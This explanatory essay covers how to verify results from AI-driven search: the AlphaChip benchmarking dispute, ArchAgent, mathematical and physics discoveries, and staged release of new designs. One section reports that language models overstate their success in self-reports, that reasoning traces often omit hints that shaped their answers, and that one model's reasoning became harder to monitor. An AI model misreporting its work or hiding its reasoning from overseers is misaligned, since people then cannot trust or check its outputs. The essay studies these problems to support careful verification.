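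If a check for earlier circuit designs misses one, that design may be patented. In Tom's Hardware's *AI's chipmaking frontier may face patent infringement hurdles*, Domenec Forte of the University of Florida points out that even circuits for adding two numbers come from a well-documented catalogue, so a request for the fastest one will probably lead to a published design. Existing tools can spot close copies, but they have more trouble once somebody has rewritten a design or run it through software that changes its structure but not its function.

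A theorem can be new even if its proof repeats a published argument. After OpenAI released its ten Lean-certified results in August 2026, two mathematicians complained that earlier work had not been credited. According to *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (Vidmar, 2026), Steven Miller of Yeshiva University objects that OpenAI's proof about sphere packing repeats an argument he published in 2016 and does not credit him. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge made a similar complaint about the result on non-sofic groups. Vidmar's account is second-hand and treats both complaints as unproven. Settling them would require comparing the old and new arguments, since Lean checks only whether each step follows. If the complaints are right, the theorems are still proved, but OpenAI should cite the earlier work, and the proofs are weaker evidence that its model is inventive.

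### AlphaChip and its stand-in score

Claims of improvement are harder to check. Researchers have argued since 2021 about whether AlphaChip, Google's reinforcement-learning system for laying out chips, beats older methods.

A computer chip consists of dozens of blocks. Each block contains up to a few hundred large components called macros, mostly memory, and a great many tiny logic gates called standard cells. Floorplanning means arranging the macros and cells so that the wires are short, the signals arrive on time and the chip uses little power. To judge an arrangement properly, engineers run it through commercial software, which can take up to 72 hours according to *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021).

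A search needs something faster, so AlphaChip uses a stand-in called the proxy cost. It places the macros on a grid one at a time, a simpler program adds the gates in clusters, and AlphaChip then receives the reward

−wirelength − λ × congestion − γ × density.

To estimate the wire needed to join several points, the program draws the smallest upright rectangle around them and adds its width and height. For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. Congestion measures how many wires compete for the same space, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The 2021 paper sets the weights on congestion and density, λ and γ, to 0.01 each.

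None of the three terms measures timing. Engineers measure it at the end, by how late the latest signal arrives (worst negative slack) and by the combined lateness of all late signals (total negative slack).

AlphaChip also learns from earlier chips. Google pre-trained it for 48 hours on 20 blocks, then trained it for up to six more hours on each new block. Mirhoseini and colleagues claim that the resulting floorplans were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Their main comparison covers five blocks of Google's AI chip, the TPU. The most delayed signal was less late in AlphaChip's layouts than in the engineers' on all five blocks, and the wires were shorter on three. The total lateness of AlphaChip's signals was lower on only two blocks. On one block it was 170 nanoseconds against the engineers' 98, which is hard to call comparable.

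### The strongest baseline

The 2021 paper also claims to beat simulated annealing and RePlAce, an academic program from the University of California, San Diego. Simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s, makes random changes to a layout. It accepts some harmful changes early on to avoid getting stuck, but fewer as it proceeds.

Markov (2024) argues in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that Google set up both of AlphaChip's baselines, RePlAce and simulated annealing, badly. RePlAce works best on millions of separate components, but Google gave it gates already grouped into clusters. Google's annealing program could only swap, shift and mirror macros. A second team at Google also let it move and shuffle them, gave it a better starting layout, and found that it usually beat AlphaChip in less time.

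Andrew Kahng's group in San Diego, which developed RePlAce, then built an even stronger annealing program. It runs 80 searches in parallel and pauses nine times to replace the rest with copies of the best eight. It reached proxy costs up to 26% lower than the group's earlier version did, using a quarter of the processors. A simulated annealing baseline can therefore be weak or strong, depending on who writes it.

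*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compares these methods on public designs. A journal accepted a much revised version in December 2025. The table gives the paper's results for BlackParrot, an open-source processor, in 45-nanometre technology. The paper counts one graphics processor as ten ordinary processors.

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire (metres) | Total lateness (ns) | Processor-hours |
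|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 | 0.3 |
| Cadence's commercial program | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 | not applicable |

The group tested three designs in each of three technologies. Annealing had a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in six of the nine cases and shorter wires in seven, but AlphaChip had less total lateness in most cases. Cadence's program had the shortest wires of any method in eight.

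Google's researchers object that the commercial program came out years after their method. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues therefore ran one design through two versions of the program that predate the 2021 paper. The layouts from both versions used about 0.88 metres of wire, compared with 1.01 metres for AlphaChip's.

### Equal computing and tuning

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, reject the San Diego group's first study because it did not run AlphaChip as the 2021 paper describes. It skipped pre-training, used 26 programs to collect experience instead of 512, and had half as many graphics processors. They write that it also stopped training too early and tested old 45- and 12-nanometre technologies. They compare testing AlphaChip without pre-training to judging AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, by a version that had never seen a game. In one of their own tests,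 AlphaChip needed 48 hours without pre-training to come close to the result it reached in six hours with pre-training.

These were fair objections, although in June 2023 Google still said in its code repository that it could not share the pre-trained model. Google released one in August 2024, and the revised study uses it. The San Diego group also doubled the training length, added 7-nanometre designs and raised the number of collecting programs to 256. They kept eight graphics processors, citing a paper in which Google researchers recommend that setup.

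On the largest design tested, which has 532 macros, AlphaChip learned nothing useful from scratch, but it reached a proxy cost of 0.707 when it started from Google's pre-trained model. Annealing reached a lower proxy cost, 0.693, in 10 hours on 80 processor threads, while AlphaChip took 189 hours on eight graphics processors and 576 threads.

Markov complains that Google's six-hour figure leaves out pre-training. How much this matters depends on how often a company reuses the model. Google pre-trained on 20 machines for 48 hours, or 960 machine-hours, and then used up to 16 × 6 = 96 machine-hours per block. Pre-training doubles the machine-hours per block if the model is used for ten blocks, and adds 10% if it is used for a hundred.

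Tuning effort is harder to equalise than computing, and the tuning in the revised study favours annealing. The group put a lot of work into its annealing program but ran AlphaChip mostly on default settings, changing one weight on the advice of Google engineers. This fairly tests what somebody would get by downloading AlphaChip and running it, but an expert might get better results. An operator can avoid this problem by fixing a tuning budget in advance, for example 20 trial runs per method. She should also count the computing those trials use, for the same reason that the IBM audit compared searches at equal tokens.

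### The same measure

In the BlackParrot table, annealing has the best proxy cost and the worst timing, while the human layout has the worst proxy cost and the best timing. Which of the two wins therefore depends on the measure. Comparing by proxy cost can also be unfair to a method that was not designed to minimise it. Google's 2020 preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that RePlAce and AlphaChip have different objective functions. The operator should compare finished layouts on the measurements that matter in the chip.

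Cheng, Kahng and colleagues checked how well the proxy predicts those measurements. They took 30 AlphaChip layouts of one 7-nanometre design and calculated Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation with proxy cost was 0.40 for final wirelength but only 0.09 for total lateness. A correlation of 0.09 means that choosing the layout with the lower proxy cost would give the better timing in about 54.5% of pairs, only slightly more than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

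Goldie and colleagues responded to an earlier version of this test by saying that stand-ins are often only weakly correlated with the real goal, and that the test had left out the worse layouts. The new test also leaves them out. Omitting them probably lowers the correlation, because bad layouts are easy to tell from good ones. But an engineer near the end of a search has only good layouts to choose from. Some later work tries to replace the stand-in. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points to power delivery and electrical characteristics as further influences on quality, and favours learning the reward from experts' layouts.

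### Repeated runs and failed runs

The San Diego group trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the same 7-nanometre design and ran annealing ten times. AlphaChip's total lateness ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds and averaged 160. Annealing's ranged from 37 to 141 and averaged 94. AlphaChip had the lower total lateness in 19 of the 90 possible pairings of an AlphaChip run with an annealing run, so someone who ran each method once would have had about a one-in-five chance of finding that AlphaChip had the better timing.

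Proxy cost varied much less, averaging 0.949 for AlphaChip and 0.926 for annealing, with a standard deviation of 0.010 for each. A few runs are enough to establish a difference in proxy cost, but timing takes many more. The main comparison in the 2021 paper gives only one value of each timing measure for each method and block, with no spread.

Some runs fail altogether. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues started AlphaChip twice on the same machine with the same settings and random seed, and it learned in one run but not in the other. When they pre-trained it themselves on eight different sets of designs, four attempts failed. A search that fails half the time takes about twice as much computation per usable result, so a report that omits the failures understates the computation needed.

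Leaving out test cases is worse, because it can make a method look better than its baseline when it isn't. Suppose the two are equally good, so that which one wins on each block is a coin toss. The method then has a 99.4% chance of winning on at least five of 20 blocks, and a paper could report just those five. Markov points out that Google had many more TPU blocks than the five it reported, and alleges cherry-picking. Goldie and colleagues deny it. Publishing the result for every block tried would settle the question.

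### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

On most measures, the released AlphaChip does not beat good annealing on public designs. But Google's claim was about its own chips, and it has not released the TPU blocks. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the 2021 comparison or check Markov's suspicion that the pre-training data included the test designs or close relatives of them.

Goldie and colleagues describe a blind test that Google ran in May 2020. Engineers ranked unlabelled layouts of 20 TPU blocks by their final measurements, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 blocks to 4 with three ties, and another by 15 to 1 with four ties. If AlphaChip and the first program were equally good, AlphaChip would win at least 13 of the 17 blocks that weren't tied only about one time in 40. The test is relevant and sensibly designed, but the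 vendors' licences forbid public comparisons, so nobody outside Google can see which programs it used or how well it set them up.

Google has also put AlphaChip's layouts into products, using 10 in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method. Markov suggests that Google may be using its own tool on unimportant blocks out of loyalty. Goldie and colleagues answer that the TPU team took a long time to persuade and had to avoid unnecessary risks. Their answer is more plausible, given the cost of a bad chip. The growing use is good evidence that the layouts work and that engineers liked them, but weak evidence that annealing would have done worse with the same effort.

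Later tests support Google on one disputed point. The San Diego group's first study found that wires were up to 10% shorter when AlphaChip's preparation step used a layout from commercial software. The 2021 paper had not mentioned using such a layout. Goldie and colleagues removed the layout and found that the results were no worse. The San Diego group's revised study also found no loss, though each side tested only one design.

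Almost everyone involved has something at stake. Goldie and colleagues say that Markov co-wrote the second Google team's unpublished paper and held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that his article disclosed neither. In December 2025, Goldie and Mirhoseini launched a chip-design company at a valuation of $750 million, according to the press release in Nenni (2025), *Ricursive Intelligence Launches Frontier AI Lab to Transform Semiconductor Design*.

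*Nature* attached a warning to the 2021 paper in September 2023, reviewed the paper again, and removed the warning a year later when it published an addendum by the authors. That kept the paper in the literature but did not supply the missing comparison. A reporter for the *Communications of the ACM* article "Updates Spark Uproar" asked Google for results on public benchmarks, but the company gave none. As of November 2025, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues knew of no published case in which outsiders had reproduced the 2021 claims.

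### Better by 5.3% or by 0.9%

The size of an improvement depends on where it is measured, even when nobody disputes the measurements. ArchAgent, a system built on AlphaEvolve, searches for cache eviction rules, called replacement policies. *ArchAgent v2* (2026) explains that the first version ran each policy in a simulator, allowed it 48 kilobytes for bookkeeping, and scored it by how many instructions the processor completed per clock cycle.

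*ArchAgent* (2026) reports that its system took two days to find a policy 5.3% better than the previous best on recorded workloads from Google's multi-core machines. On SPEC06, an older set of single-core test programs, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%, probably because engineers had already optimised heavily for SPEC06 and left less room for improvement. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* describes the SPEC06 gain as "another 0.9%", but the two gains can't be added because each is relative to the best earlier policy on its own workload.

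ArchAgent's researchers give a third figure, 2.4% on SPEC06, for adjusting a policy to a particular workload after the chip is built. A fair comparison would also adjust the older policies to that workload, if they have settings to adjust. The researchers also say that ArchAgent made its gains three to five times faster than people had developed the earlier policies. But one of them, Sagar Karandikar, told Tom's Hardware that "there is still a lot of human guidance", so the speed comparison should include the hours people spent guiding ArchAgent.

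### Asking people who worked on the same question

Some searches return a research finding, and no benchmark can measure whether it answers the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors, as experts on those questions, then graded the results.

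The agents did all the engineering without help, so checking that the code ran and the experiments finished would have revealed few problems. The original authors rejected both results because the agents had made no substantial progress on the questions themselves.

These graders had an unusual advantage because they had spent months on the same question and knew what a real answer would involve. They also knew their own answer, and may have judged a different approach harshly. Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate. The researchers also ran a second model on one of the questions, and it did no better.

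## Working out why the result works

Anyone who reads the zigzag load balancer that Cheng and colleagues' search returned can see why it works, which is unusual for a design produced by automated search. Suppose eight experts have loads of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and there are four processors. The first pass gives the processors 8, 7, 6 and 5. The second pass runs in the opposite direction, so the processor with 5 gets 4, the processor with 8 gets 1, and all four end up with a total load of 9.

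Knowing this, the operator can predict how the rule will do on loads she has never tested. It will balance them well if they fall evenly from the heaviest to the lightest. She can also see that it will fail if the heaviest load is 20 instead of 8, because that processor gets 21 while the others still get 9. And she can work out that splitting the heavy expert into two copies with a load of 10 each would reduce the load on the busiest processor to 13. She would have learned from a passed test only that the rule worked on the loads in the test.

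Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, use the philosopher Henk de Regt's definition of understanding. Roughly, people understand something if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. By that definition, an operator who thinks she knows why a design works should be able to say what it will do in a new case before she runs the simulator.

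### From a working design to a reason

The easiest method is to remove one part at a time and measure again, as Thompson did when he narrowed his tone detector down to 32 cells. This can mislead if two parts do the same job, because removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless even though the design needs one of them. The verifier should therefore also remove all the apparently useless parts together. If the design then fails, she can remove them two at a time, which takes only 190 tests for 20 parts.

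A reviewer can simplify the design by repeatedly removing parts. She keeps each removal that barely worsens performance, re-tunes what is left, and stops when any further removal would make performance noticeably worse. The aim is a design small enough for a person to follow. But the simplified design is new, so it has to go through the acceptance test again, and an explanation of it may not cover everything the original did.

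Running the search several times independently gives a reviewer designs to compare. A feature that appears in all of them probably matters, unless they inherited it from the same starting program. A feature that appears in only one may be left over from an early step. The reviewer should compare what the designs do rather than how they look. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (Brown, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which OpenEvolve wrote 73 programs that computed only 26 different functions, and programs that computed the same function could have very different text.

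Someone checking a design can also ask the search for a rule that covers many problem sizes, as AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode does. Georgiev and colleagues found that this works better with less data. When they wanted a readable program that generalised, they showed AlphaEvolve its earlier best solutions for small sizes only.

Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, did this for experiments that put several photons into a chosen entangled state, in which the photons can't be described separately. A search can quickly find an arrangement of light sources for a few photons, but the computation required increases very rapidly with the number of photons. So they trained a language model on 56 million random examples to write a short program that builds the arrangement for a state of any size. They gave the model the first three states of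 each of 20 classes.

For six classes, the model wrote a program that stayed correct beyond the three example states, and for two of those classes nobody had known a rule before. For another six, the best program reproduced all three states but failed beyond them. So half of the 12 rules that fitted every example were false. The researchers ran the programs for only five sizes, and they argue from reading the programs that the good ones work at every size. Each pass through a program's loop adds the same visible block to the experiment, which strongly suggests a proof by induction but is not yet a proof.

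A general program does not always show why it works. Brown and colleagues wanted a rule that turns one path into another while swapping two of its measurements. OpenEvolve produced a program that scored almost perfectly but explained nothing, because it only measured the first path and then searched for a second one with the right value.

Finally, the operator states a mechanism and uses it to predict the result of a case that nobody has tried. She should write the prediction down before running the test, because it is easy to think up a mechanism that fits results she already has.

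### Nikodym sets

AlphaEvolve's work on Nikodym sets shows how useful an explanation can be. As with Kakeya sets, the grid has q × q × q points for a large prime q. For every point of the grid, a Nikodym set must contain all the other points on some line through that point. The aim is to leave as many points as possible out of the set.

AlphaEvolve left out eight surfaces, given by the points (x, y, xⁱy) for i from −4 to 4 except 0. Each has about q² points, so it left out about 8q² points. Google's Deep Think replaced the 4 with a number that could grow with q, and estimated that one could leave out about 2q² ln q points. Its output described the argument as only heuristic. Georgiev and colleagues write that the surfaces were complicated and that Deep Think had difficulty analysing them.

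Tao (2025), in *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields*, describes what happened when people examined the argument. They saw that the surfaces were not needed for that estimate, because random deletion does just as well. Delete each point with a probability of 2 log q/q. A line through a given point has q − 1 other points, and the chance that they all survive is

(1 − 2 log q/q)^(q−1) ≈ e^(−2 log q) = 1/q².

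About q² lines pass through the point, so on average about one of them survives. Deleting slightly fewer points raises that average to a small power of q. The chance that a point has no surviving line is then so small that its sum over all q³ points is also small. Some set of this kind must therefore work, which proves the estimate.

The argument also led to an improvement. A surface of any degree removes about q² points, but the chance that a line misses it depends on the degree D (the highest power in its equation). That chance is roughly the probability that shuffling D cards leaves none in its original place, which is 1/2 for D = 2, 1/3 for D = 3, 3/8 for D = 4, and close to 1/e, or 0.37, for high degrees. Quadratic surfaces (D = 2) are the best choice because lines are most likely to miss them. If each of k quadratic surfaces misses half the lines, about q²/2ᵏ lines through a point miss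 all of them. This number stays above 1 until k reaches 2 log q/log 2, or about 2.89 log q.

Deep Think then found where the new design would fail. If a point lies on a deleted quadratic surface, almost every line through it meets the surface a second time, because a quadratic equation with one solution usually has another. Tao avoided this problem by adding some random points back, which reduced the gain but allowed a full proof.

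| Construction | Points left out, main term | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's eight surfaces | 8q² | suggested by computed sizes |
| Deep Think's extension | 2q² log q | heuristic |
| Random deletion | 2q² log q | proved |
| Random quadratic surfaces, some points restored | 2.44q² log q | proved |
| Random quadratic surfaces | 2.89q² log q | conjecture |

If we ignore the smaller terms, random deletion overtakes the eight surfaces once q passes about 55. The final proof is entirely human, but Tao says the computer's partial results and heuristics were instrumental in finding it.

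The group repeated the exercise in two dimensions, where AlphaEvolve found a good construction for certain values of q. After Tao wrote it out, the mathematician Ferdinand Ihringer noticed that it was a special case of a known construction. An explained design is easier to compare with earlier work, because a reader can recognise the idea even in different notation.

Few operators can expect this much, because the construction started as a short algebraic formula and one of the world's leading mathematicians worked on it.

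### Krenn's quantum experiments

Mario Krenn, a physicist who designs experiments by computer, has had to explain much stranger-looking results. Krenn and Champion write that understanding the physics behind such a design usually takes weeks. Live Science's *AI designs quantum physics experiments beyond what any human has conceived* gives a similar figure, days or even weeks, for the output of his early program MELVIN. It quotes Krenn as saying that once his group understood one of MELVIN's solutions, they could generalise it immediately.

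His group therefore built a new program, Theseus, to return designs that people could use in other contexts. It represents an experiment as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and removes every unnecessary line. Krenn says that people can usually understand the result at once. One design produced entangled pairs of two-level particles along with a signal that they were ready. The group saw which structure made the design work and extended the idea to particles with more levels. Krenn is judging his own program, but the extension did test the group's understanding, because it applied the idea to a case the search had not covered.

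Another design was for entanglement swapping, which entangles two particles that have never interacted. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that the design looked nothing like the standard experiment from 1993, and that Krenn "was convinced that it must be wrong". It used an idea from a separate field, multiphoton interference, and was simpler than the standard method. The group confirmed the design with a separate mathematical analysis, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that they had built the experiment and that it worked.

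### Gravitational-wave detectors

The detector designs were harder to explain. A gravitational-wave detector such as LIGO sends laser light along two arms several kilometres long and measures tiny changes in their lengths. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used about 1.5 million processor-hours to search for better layouts in simulation. They compared the results with Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO, and re-tuned Voyager for each range of frequencies. The paper's text gives 50 designs that beat Voyager, although its breakdown by frequency range adds up to 59.

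Rana Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the first outputs were "just a mess". To simplify them, the researchers set each mirror in turn to its highest or lowest transparency and kept the new setting if the sensitivity hardly changed. They removed unnecessary spaces between components in the same way. This usually eliminated most of the lasers. They then replaced complicated groups of mirrors with single mirrors where they could, and optimised what was left.

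When the researchers compared the simplified designs, they found that most feed each arm from its own laser. LIGO instead splits the beam from one laser at the corner where its arms meet. The design for a wide range of frequencies needs two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager needs one 152-watt laser.

Krenn and colleagues explain three designs in detail. The supernova design contains a short cavity (a space where light bounces back and forth) between two mirrors that weigh only 10 grams each. The researchers attributed its sensitivity to radiation pressure, the slight push that light gives a mirror. To check, they gave every mirror in the simulation infinite mass so that light could no longer move it. The signal was about 1,000 times as strong with radiation pressure as without it, while the quantum noise was only a little higher. This is good evidence for the mechanism because the test removed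 one physical effect without changing the layout.

The analysis also showed that the short cavities in the simplified designs had far too much thermal noise, which comes from the random motion of atoms in the mirror coatings. A longer cavity spreads the light over a larger area of the mirror, which averages out more of this motion. So the researchers raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised again.

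The wide-range design has an extra three-kilometre cavity that filters the light before it reaches the detector. Understanding it took months, according to Quanta Magazine, and Adhikari's team concluded that it probably reduced quantum noise by a method Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier. The third design, for signals from merged neutron stars, is the least intuitive. Simplifying it halved its sensitivity, so the published explanation applies to a weaker detector and doesn't cover how the discarded parts provided the other half.

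The researchers studied several other designs less fully and published the whole collection online as the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo, partly hoping that other physicists would find new techniques in it. They have fully explained only about one design in twenty, even though they wanted to understand their results and had built tools to help.

### Explanations that the system supplies

All of this takes so much work that an operator may prefer to ask the system for its reasons, which language models readily give. Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, tested such reports in a setting where they could check nearly every one. In the word game Contexto, the player looks for a hidden word, and the game gives each guess an exact rank by how close it is in meaning, with the hidden word at rank 1. Three language models each ran an evolutionary search, which kept the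 five best candidates and asked the model to vary them. With each proposal, the model estimated the word's chance of reaching the top 100 and wrote a short rationale.

The study covers 200 runs and 12,249 reports, including some from a simpler search without evolution. When the hidden word was "fever", one report gave a proposal an 80% chance of reaching the top 100, but the proposal's best word ranked 5,053rd. The table compares the average stated chance with what happened in the evolutionary searches.

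| Model | Stated chance of top 100 | Actual share in top 100 | Overstated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% | 4.8 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% | 6.1 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% | 9.3 |

Gemma's confidence estimates were the furthest from the truth, but in a typical run they were still higher for a successful proposal than for an unsuccessful one about 72% of the time. An operator could use such estimates to decide what to test first.

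The rationales helped even less. The model wrote each one after choosing its words, so the rationale can't have affected that choice, but it could have affected the next variation because the search passed it on. Pan and colleagues replayed 754 of these steps with the real rationale, an unrelated one, meaningless filler or no rationale. The real rationale brought no detectable improvement. Their intervals rule out a benefit of more than about 250 places, in a game where ranks ran to almost 80,000.

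Selection did not improve the reports either. Candidates with accurate reports were no more likely to survive, and their descendants' reports were no more accurate. An operator could reward accurate reports in the scorer, but Pan and colleagues warn that the search would then optimise the reports too.

These results come from one word game and fairly small models. There is also little to say about why a guess at a hidden word should be right. Comments on a program are more promising, because a reader can compare them with the code.

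Brown and colleagues looked at such comments while using OpenEvolve to find bijections, rules that pair off the members of two sets with none left over. OpenEvolve succeeded once, and that program came with a comment of more than 600 words that included a sketch of why the rule is reversible. The rule pairs two sets of paths, all with equal numbers of up and down steps. Paths in the first set may go below their starting level but can return to it only after a multiple of four steps, while paths in the second set never go below their starting level.

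The program cuts a path at its first return to the starting level, removes the first and last steps of the piece before the cut, and flips that piece if it was below the starting level. It converts the rest of the path by the same rule. If the piece was originally above the starting level, the program puts an up step before it and a down step after it, then adds the converted rest. If the piece was below, the program puts the up and down steps around the converted rest instead, then adds the trimmed and flipped piece.

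Reversing this requires knowing which part is inside. The comment proposes working backwards from both parts and seeing which reconstruction is valid, but it is much easier to count the up steps. The piece had a multiple of four steps before the cut, so once trimmed it has an odd number of up steps, while the rest of the path has an even number. An odd count inside therefore means that the piece was above the starting level. The comment is useful, as Brown and colleagues say, provided that a mathematician checks it carefully, but it leaves out this counting argument, which is the simplest reason the result works.

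Other comments were worse. In a side experiment, the researchers gave OpenEvolve a formula and asked for a family of objects that the formula counts. The programs often had long comments with elaborate, promising definitions, but these turned out to be ill-defined or nonsensical when somebody tried to construct an example. On another problem, some responses correctly named a known bijection but attached the name to the wrong rule. Using a language model to judge the programs did not solve this, because the same model's scores for the same program ranged from the lowest possible to the highest.

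OpenAI has explained some of its mathematical results differently, with walkthroughs reconstructed from reasoning traces, the text a model writes while it works on a problem. These can show which ideas led to a proof and which approaches failed. A mathematician can check the mathematics in a walkthrough, but it is much harder to establish whether the model really reached its answer that way.

Reasoning traces can leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Newer models may not be easier to follow. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. An operator who relies on traces therefore has to check with each new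 model that they are still informative.

### Whether explanations help people catch wrong answers

A poor explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In 2021, Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their results.

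Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on that study, later argued that explanations help mainly when they let a person check the answer. Most explanations show which parts of the input influenced the system, but a person can know that and still be unable to tell whether the answer is right. Experiments with mazes, where checking a given route is much easier than finding one, support their argument. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported in 2023 that when a maze was hard, people accepted fewer wrong answers if the system showed its route as well as naming an exit.

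A larger experiment also fits the argument. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect, but people relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contained contradictions or came with sources.

The best evidence against Fok and Weld comes from a 2023 study by Valerie Chen, Vera Liao and colleagues, which compared explanations that highlighted influential features with explanations that showed similar examples. The highlighted features increased overreliance, while the examples helped people and the system do better together than either did alone. Although similar examples cannot prove that an answer is right, they can show that it is poorly supported, for instance when they disagree with one another. The participants thought aloud as they worked,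 so the study is better evidence of how examples help than of how much they help. It suggests that "checkable" is too narrow a criterion, because an explanation can also help by showing people when to be suspicious.

These experiments used short tasks with known answers, while an operator may spend weeks on one design in a field she knows well. She could be better at spotting a bad explanation, or more attached to one that sounds good. In either case, she can ask for explanations specific enough to test. If the explanation is "The gain comes from light pushing the 10-gram mirrors", she can make the mirrors heavier in the simulator and see whether the gain disappears. She has no way to test an explanation as vague as "This layout balances the competing effects".

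## Deciding whether to use the result, and how to release it

By this stage the operator may have a proof of some properties, test results for others and a partial explanation. She still has to weigh what she would gain from a sound design against the harm a faulty one would do.

### How much confidence is enough

Suppose that replacing an old design with a new one would gain 1 million if the new one is sound and lose 20 million if it has a serious fault. If p is the operator's probability that it is sound, her expected gain in millions is

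p × 1 − (1 − p) × 20.

This is positive only if p is above 20/21, or about 95%. At 90% confidence, she would lose 1.1 million on average. But if she could detect a fault early and go back to the old design, so that a fault cost only 1 million, any confidence above 50% would be enough.

An easy way to undo the release can therefore help her more than another month of testing, provided she detects the fault in time. If she detects 90% of faults early and the rest still cost 20 million, a fault costs 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 million on average. She then needs a confidence of 2.9/3.9, or 74%.

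| Share of faults detected early | Average cost of a fault | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 million | 50% |
| 99% | 1.19 million | 54% |
| 90% | 2.9 million | 74% |
| 50% | 10.5 million | 91% |
| None | 20 million | 95% |

The same arithmetic shows how much she should pay for a further check. At 90% confidence, if she could not undo the decision, she would leave the design unused and gain nothing. A perfect check would let her use it in the 90% of cases where it is sound, so she should pay at most 900,000 for one, and less for a check that makes mistakes.

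The rule works badly for harm that nobody can undo, because a good average doesn't help someone who can't continue after the first loss. Suppose a company makes 20 releases, each with 96% confidence, the original stakes and an expected gain of 160,000. The chance that all 20 designs are sound is only 0.96²⁰, or 44%, so if a single failure would close the company, it will probably close. Injuries raise another objection, because the company gets the gain while the harm falls on people who never agreed to the exchange.

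The rule also depends on a probability, p, that the operator rarely knows well. If 19 of the last 20 designs from her search were sound, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 75% to 99.9%. At the bottom of that range she would lose 4.25 million on average, and at the top she would gain almost 1 million. She can settle the decision without a better estimate of p by making the first release smaller or quicker to reverse, which reduces the possible loss, until the decision is the same across the whole range.

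An inconclusive check should not count as a pass. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, describes an analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. The calculated stresses were low enough, but there was too little evidence that they would stay the same on a finer mesh. Tan had fixed the required evidence in advance, so the stress criteria did not pass and were referred to an engineer for judgement. Tan recommends deciding beforehand whether missing evidence will lead to rejection, a fallback or a decision by an authorised person.

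### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits the damage a fault can do before someone notices it. For example, the operator of a new job scheduler first runs it beside the old one. Both receive the same jobs, but only the old scheduler's decisions take effect, and the operator logs what the new one would have done. This exposes crashes, slow responses and absurd choices at almost no risk. The logs are a poor measure of how much the new scheduler would save, because each placement changes which machines are free for the next job, and the new scheduler's placements are never carried out.

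Next she gives it a small share of real jobs. Suppose the system handles 10 million jobs a day and the new scheduler fails on one in a million. It would fail about ten times a day in full use, but only about once in ten days with a 1% share, so a one-day trial at 1% has a 90% chance of showing nothing wrong. Even ten days at 1% cover only as many jobs as 2.4 hours of full use. The small share reduces the daily damage but delays discovery by the same factor. She therefore raises the share in steps and stays at each step long enough for the failures she worries about to appear.

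She writes down the stopping conditions before the trial starts, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the new design. For example, she might go back to the old scheduler if any job disappears or if the average wait rises by more than 5%. If she checks a noisy average every day against a limit it would exceed by chance one day in 20, she has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. That is acceptable if going back causes little disruption. Otherwise she needs a higher limit or a longer averaging period.

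Monitoring should include quantities that the scorer left out. A search scored on saving computing resources may have found a rule that makes low-priority jobs wait for days, and a chart of resources saved would not show those delays. Permanently leaving a small random share of jobs on the old scheduler also helps, because she can then check whether the new rule is still better if the workload changes.

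Reverting to the old design works only if it is still installed and can read the current data, so whoever releases the new design should rehearse reverting. Switching programs may not be enough if the new design has changed how the system stores its files. A circuit built into a chip can't be reverted, which is a good reason to insist on a proof of equivalence before manufacture.

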